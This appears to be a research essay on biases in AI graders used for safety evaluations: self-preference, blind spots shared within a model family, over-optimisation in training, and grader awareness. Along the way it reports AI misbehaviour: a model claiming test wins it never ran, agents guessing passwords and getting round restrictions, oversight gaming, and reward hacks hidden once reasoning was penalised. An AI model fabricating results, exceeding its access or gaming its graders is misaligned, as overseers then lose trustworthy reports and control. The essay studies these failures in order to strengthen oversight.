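A grader can also be too lenient without recognising that a response came from its own model family. Suppose a user asks for interview questions that would quietly screen out pregnant applicants, but describes the task as planning for staff absences. The tested model treats this as ordinary office work and helps. A grader with similar training may make the same mistake and score the response as harmless.

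Goel and colleagues measured this kind of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, they share many of their mistakes. The researchers found that graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a grader from another company may share some blind spots with the model it grades.

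Blind spots shared by a model and its grader could matter a great deal for harmful compliance, because a model often complies when it fails to detect the harm. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful responses from unrelated models but only 50% of those from its own family, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses from both. If 2% of each model's responses are harmful, the grader would report a rate of 2.58% for an unrelated model and 1.98% for a model from its own family. The second rate is 23% lower, even though the two models are equally safe.

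#### Learning from the grader's family

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, another 2025 paper, Li, Sun and colleagues found that graders favoured models trained on data from a related source. The source could be the grader itself, a model it was derived from, a model derived from it, or another model in its family. The researchers consider this bias harder to detect than earlier ones, since the tested model may have learned the family's patterns of wording and judgement without sounding obviously like the grader.

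The conditions for this probably exist at Anthropic. Anthropic says the training data for Fable 5.1 includes "synthetic data generated by other models", but doesn't say whether those include the models it uses as graders.

### Anthropic's self-recognition test

Anthropic often has Claude review transcripts of other Claude models, so it tests whether a Claude grader might "intentionally or accidentally" collude with a model it recognises as itself or another Claude model.

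A small Claude model produces transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The grader scores how safely the agent behaved in each transcript, on a scale from 0 to 10. It does this twice, once after reading a label that attributes the transcript to Claude and once after reading one that attributes it to another company's model. Because the transcript is the same, any consistent difference between the two scores comes from the label.

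Anthropic runs the test in four variants. The grader's instructions either identify it as Claude or don't, and the grader either reasons before scoring or scores immediately. The agent in the transcripts is from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model class, and is not used as a grader. A grader scoring its own transcripts might recognize them regardless of the label.

| Grader | Extra leniency when the label says "Claude", in points out of 10 |
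|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1, not statistically significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4, depending on the variant |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though a very small one. The bias shows no steady trend, since it disappeared with Opus 4.8 and came back in the more capable Mythos 5.1.

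The 0.1 describes how Mythos 5.1 behaves as a grader. It doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1's own safety scores are 0.1 points too high, because those scores depend on the model that graded them. The most recent harmful-request grader Anthropic has named is Opus 4.6, which showed a bias of less than 0.2 points.

#### What the test can miss

A grader can identify who wrote a response without relying on the label. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the method no longer works because Claude can tell that the Haiku transcripts come from a Claude model. If so, the grader may disregard a label that names another company. Suppose it adds half a point to anything that reads like Claude, whatever the label. The scores under both labels then rise by half a point, so the difference between them is zero and the test finds no bias.

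The test also can't detect blind spots that the grader shares with the model it scores. If the grader doesn't recognise an agent's action as dangerous, it will give the transcript the same high score under both labels. A grader can therefore get a perfect result on this test and still miss many of its family's failures.

Mowshowitz suggests giving the grader real transcripts from Claude and from other models, then comparing its scores with those of a different judge. This would capture the effect of the grader recognizing a model's style and at least some of the blind spots it shares with that model, although the second judge may have its own biases.

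The test also measures an average score, whereas a harmful-compliance rate counts passes and failures. An average increase of 0.1 points could mean that 10% of the transcripts gained one point each. With a pass mark of 5, the bias would change 10% of the verdicts if all of those transcripts had scored 4, but none if they had all scored 1. To know the effect on a rate, readers would need Anthropic to publish how many transcripts crossed a given pass mark.

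A grader can also be lenient towards a model from its own family by raising fewer false alarms. If it raised half as many in the same example, with a true rate of 2%, the reported rate would fall from 2.58% to 2.09%. That would be closer to the truth, but the model would still have an unfair advantage over a competitor whose acceptable responses the grader flagged more often.

Finally, the transcripts show agents breaking rules on their own initiative. A grader might score another agent's use of permissions impartially but score its own family's answers to questions about drugs more leniently.

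### Reasons to expect a small effect

Some self-preference in experiments is justified. If a grader prefers its own answers 60% of the time, and they are better 58% of the time, the bias is 2 percentage points. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tried to separate justified preference from bias, using mathematics, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. They found that much of the preference shown by stronger models was justified, because their answers were more often right. But models still tended to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. Harmful requests usually have no answer key, so it is harder to tell how much of a preference is justified.

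A model can also be biased against itself. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 an older test in which it picked the best AI system from a set of benchmark scores, or the best of several poems attributed to different systems. A control version replaced the systems' names with code names, so the model couldn't tell which scores or poem were supposed to be its own. Opus 4.5 showed less self-preference than other recent Claude models on both tasks, and on the benchmark task it was biased against itself.

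Claude graders can also flag Claude models too readily. Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview for signs of deliberate underperformance and other odd behaviour. A researcher read the 20 transcripts or excerpts that scored above the thresholds for review, and Anthropic concluded that only one showed genuine signs of underperformance. Many of the others contained something worth noticing, such as a refusal or an attempt to cheat, but in at least one case the grader apparently misread a long transcript because it saw only part of it. Reviews of flagged material, including this one, can't show what the grader missed.

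A model may also be able to recognise a failure by a close relative, or even by itself. Grading is easier than responding well under pressure, because the grader has a rubric and can see how the conversation ended. Models also don't always fail out of ignorance. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the model did something that it internally represented as wrong or against the rules. In one coding session, it reported that its new strategy had won test games, but it had never run them, and the tool's descriptions indicated that it was inventing the result. A grader with the same knowledge could recognise such a claim as false. These are selected cases, though, so they don't show what share of failures a related grader would catch.

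A company's own model may be the best grader available. It can be more capable than the alternatives, and the company may have trained it on the principles behind the grading policy. Using it also avoids sending a competitor thousands of responses about weapons and self-harm. If the only independent grader is much less accurate, switching to it could make the published rate less accurate too.

Family bias is much less likely to distort comparisons between one company's models than comparisons between companies, because equal leniency towards two models doesn't change their order. Self-preference could explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 only if the grader favoured Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, for example because it was more closely related to Opus 5 or shared more of its blind spots.

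### Grading by another company's model

Anthropic has published one comparison of its own grader with a competitor's, for political even-handedness. It is the clearest published example of a company making this check, but even-handedness is a different trait from harmful compliance, since a model can treat both parties alike and still comply with harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which six models responded to pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. Sonnet 4.5 graded all six, including itself. It checked whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

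| Model | Even-handed, as graded by Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Sonnet 4.5 placed itself fourth, behind two competitors, so any self-preference was too weak to put Claude first, though it could still have raised Claude's scores. The settings also varied between models. For example, the Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system prompt.

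Anthropic then had other models grade part of the test. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. The 2-point gap suggests that being from the same family had little effect on the verdicts. In a similar test, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

Agreement is high partly because many of the pairs are easy passes. If both graders passed about 90% of the pairs, as the scores in the table suggest, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.67 for the two Claude graders and 0.56 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between the agreement percentages.

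Agreement also doesn't show that either grader is right. If two graders made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 92% agreement would mean each was wrong about 4% of the time. But if a shared blind spot also led both to the same wrong verdict on 10% of the pairs, each would be wrong about 14% of the time, and they would still agree on 92%.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the graders gave to the models.

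| Measure | Correlation of Sonnet 4.5's scores with Opus 4.1's | Correlation of Sonnet 4.5's scores with GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concludes that the results didn't depend strongly on the choice of grader. That is fair as a broad description, but these correlations are a poor test for self-preference. Suppose another grader gave the same even-handedness scores as Sonnet 4.5 did, but added 3 points for each of the two Claude models. Opus 4.1 would move into first place and Sonnet 4.5 would tie with Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 0.99. Llama 4 scores so far below the other models that any grader that also puts it far behind will correlate highly with Sonnet 4.5. A correlation of 0.86 across only six models is also very imprecise, with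 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.98.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives more detail on the check with GPT-5, which covered 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed more about Llama 4 than about any other model, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic read the responses and found that the two graders had interpreted the rubric differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response sounded neutral but avoided the request, or one side got a much more persuasive answer. Anthropic also couldn't set exactly the same pass mark for both graders, because it used the probabilities that Sonnet 4.5 assigned to possible verdicts but had only GPT-5's written verdicts.

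Claude's reading seems closer to the rubric, which asks for similar depth and strength of evidence. This supports the case for using a grader that can apply the developer's standard, but it also shows how a model family could gain an advantage without favouritism. If Anthropic trains its models to give both sides equally substantial answers, and its grader gives that quality particular weight, Claude will score well on something to which another company's grader might give less weight.

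#### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Neither company had previously published safety results for its own models from tests run by its main competitor.

OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic graders had made errors. Such errors are a particular problem in comparisons between companies, because a developer usually refines a grader using its mistakes on the developer's own models. The grader is then less tested on the other company's style of refusal and may score unfamiliar responses too harshly or too leniently. A small difference in scores between an OpenAI model and a Claude model could therefore come from the grader.

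The exercise also couldn't measure self-preference, because each company used its own prompts as well as its own graders. Measuring it would require graders from both companies to judge the same responses from both companies' models. The invented results below show the share of responses each grader marks harmful.

| | Claude responses | GPT responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude grader | 3.0% | 5.0% |
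| GPT grader | 4.5% | 5.5% |

The Claude grader is more lenient than the GPT grader, by 1.5 points on Claude's responses and 0.5 on GPT's. The extra point on Claude's responses is evidence of a family effect, but either grader could be responsible. The Claude grader may be missing harmful responses from Claude, or the GPT grader may be missing some from GPT or raising false alarms about Claude. To find out, people would have to label the responses on which the graders disagree.

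Such a test is feasible for large effects. With 10,000 responses from each company and graders that disagree on 3% of them, chance would rarely produce a family effect of more than about 0.5 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points would take nearly 60,000 responses from each company.

### What evaluators inside the companies could check

Outsiders can't run this test on the published results because they don't have the stored responses, the rubrics or, in most cases, the grader's name. Evaluators with access inside a company could run it, starting by confirming which model graded each test, whether it is related to the tested model, and whether its family produced any of the tested model's training data. A company could publish these facts without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

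The evaluators could then have graders from two or more other companies apply the developer's rubric to a sample of the stored responses, without telling them which model wrote each one. They could also add responses from competitors' models to the developer's usual grading process. To test whether graders recognise their family's style, they could have an unrelated model rewrite all the responses in the same plain style and repeat the grading. If a grader's leniency towards its family disappeared, style would probably be the cause. The evaluators would have to check that the rewriting hadn't removed harmful details.

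Shared blind spots are harder to find because every grader may pass the same harmful response. To find them, people would need to read a random sample of the responses that all the graders passed. In the running example, with a true rate of 2% and a grader that catches 80% of harmful responses, they would have to read about 2,400 passed responses to find 10 harmful ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have policy experts who could do this, but an outside evaluator should choose the sample and publish the result.

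Anthropic had its own model Mythos Preview review its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, seemingly with access to internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the assessment fair but mild in places. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this an underused way to verify claims that depend on confidential information. Thomas argues that people can more easily trust a company not to lie about a model's answer than trust the company's own judgement on a question in which it has an interest. Buck Shlegeris replied that Anthropic should also submit versions of the summary that were unreasonable to various degrees, to see whether the model objected. Evaluators could test a harmful-compliance grader for family bias in a similar way. They could add increasingly serious harm to responses from models in the grader's family and from a competitor's models, then compare how serious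 the harm had to become before the grader failed each response.

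## What happens when a similar grader is used in training?

Training a model against a grader can create blind spots that the two share, whereas a grader from the model's own family may share them only by coincidence. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a score, called a reward, based on a safety policy, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If the developer later tests the model with the same grader or a similar one, that grader may miss the failures that training rewarded.

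### How a grader's verdict becomes a reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe one such method, developed at OpenAI:

1. The researchers wrote simple yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with some part of the request.
2. They wrote rules to rank combinations of these statements. When the policy calls for a refusal, a brief apology and a clear refusal are ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.
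3. A grader model read each response and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers tuned its instructions on 518 responses that they had labelled themselves.
4. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four responses of known quality, then weighted the grader's probabilities so that better responses would score higher.
5. During training, they added the weighted probabilities to a separate score for helpfulness.

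The reward for a response was therefore

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is its weight. The researchers split the policy into small questions because models answer those more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Even so, accuracy on the labelled responses ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

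OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with another method from 2024, deliberative alignment. A model first receives each prompt with the relevant policy and reasons about the policy before answering. A judge model that also receives the policy discards unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains the new model on the rest, with the policy removed from the prompts. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward depends on whether the model refused correctly.

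The 2025 work on safe-completions kept both stages but changed the reward. OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6, and a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.3 gets 0.3. A severe violation gets 0 however helpful it is.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old criterion was whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one is whether the response would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods but not detailed, practical help. This is harder to grade because it is a matter of degree. The reward for helpfulness also pushes the model towards the most useful response that the safety grader will accept. If the grader mistakenly gives a harmful but fully helpful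 response 0.9 for safety, that response gets a higher reward than a safe alternative with a helpfulness of 0.6.

### Learning the grader's mistakes

The policy affects training only through the grader's scores. Random mistakes would largely average out, but if the grader consistently scores one kind of response too highly, the model can learn to produce more of it. The score then improves more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure, which researchers call over-optimisation.

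Suppose a grader catches 90% of openly harmful responses but only 10% of harmful responses that begin with a refusal and then help. The doctor's note response is an example of the second kind if the policy bars any help with forgery. An independent grader catches 80% of each kind, and neither grader flags harmless responses. The table shows invented results for 1,000 harmful requests before and after training against the first grader.

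| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful responses | 100 | 10 |
| Refusals followed by harmful help | 20 | 40 |
| True rate of harmful compliance | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| Rate reported by the training grader | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Rate reported by the independent grader | 9.6% | 4.0% |

Training reduced harmful compliance by 58%, but the reduction appears to be 86% when measured with the grader used in training. Training mostly removed the failures that this grader could detect, so its sensitivity fell from 77% to 26%. Correcting its results using the old sensitivity would therefore still give an estimate of the remaining harmful compliance that is far too low.

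Mu and colleagues found evidence that models learn a grader's mistakes. They trained models against graders of different sizes and used their largest grader to test all of them. The models trained against smaller graders were about as safe as the others, but they refused more acceptable requests. The researchers' explanation is that the small graders mainly encouraged refusal. Human ratings caused a similar problem in an early run. They included too few examples of bad refusals, and the resulting model got a perfect safety score but refused every acceptable request in the test.

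Anthropic found a more recent case while training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers. Some training tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so they rewarded it for guessing common ones. Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this flaw, and Mythos 5.1 and the other Claude models tested still tried to guess login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps to get around the restrictions. The fault was in the design of the tasks, and Anthropic doesn't attribute it to a safety grader, but the case shows that a habit learned from a faulty reward can carry over to tasks outside training.

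### Measuring the gap

Researchers can measure over-optimisation by comparing the training grader's verdicts with those of graders not used in training. Mu and colleagues published figures that allow a rough version of this comparison. They took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled five responses to each from three models. One model had only helpfulness training. The other two also had safety training, one based on human ratings and the other on the rule-based rewards. The table gives the percentage of responses that each grader classified as not unsafe.

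| Model | Training grader | OpenAI moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 69.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| With human safety ratings | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| With rule-based rewards | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 |

The rule-based rewards improved safety by 26.7 points when measured with the training grader, but by only 9.5 points when measured with Meta's Llama Guard 2. On its own, this difference of about 17 points looks like strong over-optimisation.

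However, the model trained on human ratings shows the same pattern. It improved by 30.5 points according to the training grader and 13.1 according to Llama Guard, again a difference of about 17 points. The difference therefore arises mainly because Llama Guard rated the first model more leniently. The rule-based model scored below the one trained on human ratings by 3.8 points according to the training grader and 3.6 according to Llama Guard, so the training grader doesn't appear to have favoured the model that learned from it.

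This evidence is reassuring but limited. The published standard errors are too large to rule out an effect of somewhat less than 1 point, which would matter for a model with a failure rate of about 4%. The moderation model is not a fully independent check, because the researchers also used it to select the prompts and filter training data. The models saw each safety prompt only once in this stage of training, and a longer run would give them more opportunity to learn the grader's mistakes.

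### What limits the effect

Some agreement between a model and its training grader is desirable. A developer wants the model to follow its policy, so if training and testing both apply that policy, a better score partly reflects success in following it. The agreement is a problem only when the grader misreads the policy or the policy is wrong.

Developers can also separate testing from training by using new prompts, a separate grader or human reviewers. New prompts show whether what the model learned carries over to other prompts, but they don't expose a mistake in the grader. A model that has learned to refuse and then help will do so on new prompts too, and the same grader will pass it. A separate grader can expose the mistake if it doesn't make the same one, and human reviewers can if they read responses the original grader passed.

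Mu and colleagues used all of these separations. They acknowledged that using the same yes-or-no statements in training and testing could produce "correlated errors", even though the prompts didn't overlap. They also used other graders and had members of their team label responses without knowing which model had written them. These reviewers judged 97.3% of the rule-based model's responses not unsafe, compared with 93.6% for the model trained only for helpfulness. The reviewers knew the policy well, so they could catch the grader's misreadings but were less suited to questioning the policy.

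To evaluate safe-completions, OpenAI recruited outside reviewers and did not show them its policy. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model safe, compared with 85% for o3. Since the reviewers agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader that GPT-5 was safer, the improvement wasn't just a product of that grader or of OpenAI's definition of harm. OpenAI also withheld the policy from the model that graded the severity of failures.

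The recent system cards mostly describe keeping evaluation separate from training for tests other than those of harmful compliance. OpenAI used some new attackers in Astra's jailbreak tests, as described earlier, and built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions only after training. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own alignment tests. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 doesn't reuse the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. It doesn't say this about the harmful-request tests, for which the main documented check is the policy experts' review of transcripts.

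Since neither company names the grader behind its latest compliance rates, readers can't tell whether that grader or a close relative also supplied rewards.

### Models that reason about being graded

A model may also learn that graders exist and behave differently when it expects one. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. When the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". To measure both, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the reasoning Astra wrote during tests.

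Astra showed more metagaming than GPT-5.6 Sol in some settings and less in others. It was especially common in a hacking test with very difficult or impossible tasks, where Astra mostly considered whether the task was impossible on purpose. OpenAI also saw metagaming increase slightly during training, though this varied by dataset. It says tests with metagaming can be treated much like tests the model saw during training.

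Anthropic measured "verbalized grader awareness" during the training of Mythos 5.1 by using Claude Opus 4.8 to flag reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, Opus flagged such reasoning in most of the long agentic coding episodes. The rate stayed fairly constant after that, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused it. In training tasks on alignment and on being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% at the end. Anthropic considers awareness in these tasks more worrying because it could undermine oversight.

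Neither company took these measurements on the tests that produce its compliance rates. If 5% of the passes in such a test depended on the model's awareness of a grader, a model with a reported failure rate of 0.5% would fail about 5.5% of the time in ordinary use. But the real effect could be much smaller, since a model can mention a grader and still respond as it otherwise would. Anthropic doesn't think the model exploited the grader in most of the cases it flagged, and OpenAI cautions that its monitor can't establish what caused a response.

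Experiments can show whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior by changing those beliefs. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task. This is evidence of a causal effect in one model, but it concerns shortcuts in assigned work, not responses to harmful requests. A developer could run a similar experiment with a compliance test by adding, to half of the prompts, a cue that a grader will read the response.

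The effect could also make a score too low. OpenAI notes that a model may be less careful when it believes a situation is artificial. In simulated hacking tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes attacked targets outside the task. The institute couldn't tell how much that suspicion had influenced the attacks.

One partial check is to remove the cases in which a model mentions being tested and recalculate the result. OpenAI did this with simulated coding work, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the cases where neither model showed awareness, so openly expressed awareness doesn't explain the difference.

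This check fails if a model is aware of the test but doesn't write that down. Google mistakenly penalised written reasoning in a small training run. Hacking-related terms in that reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26%. According to Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
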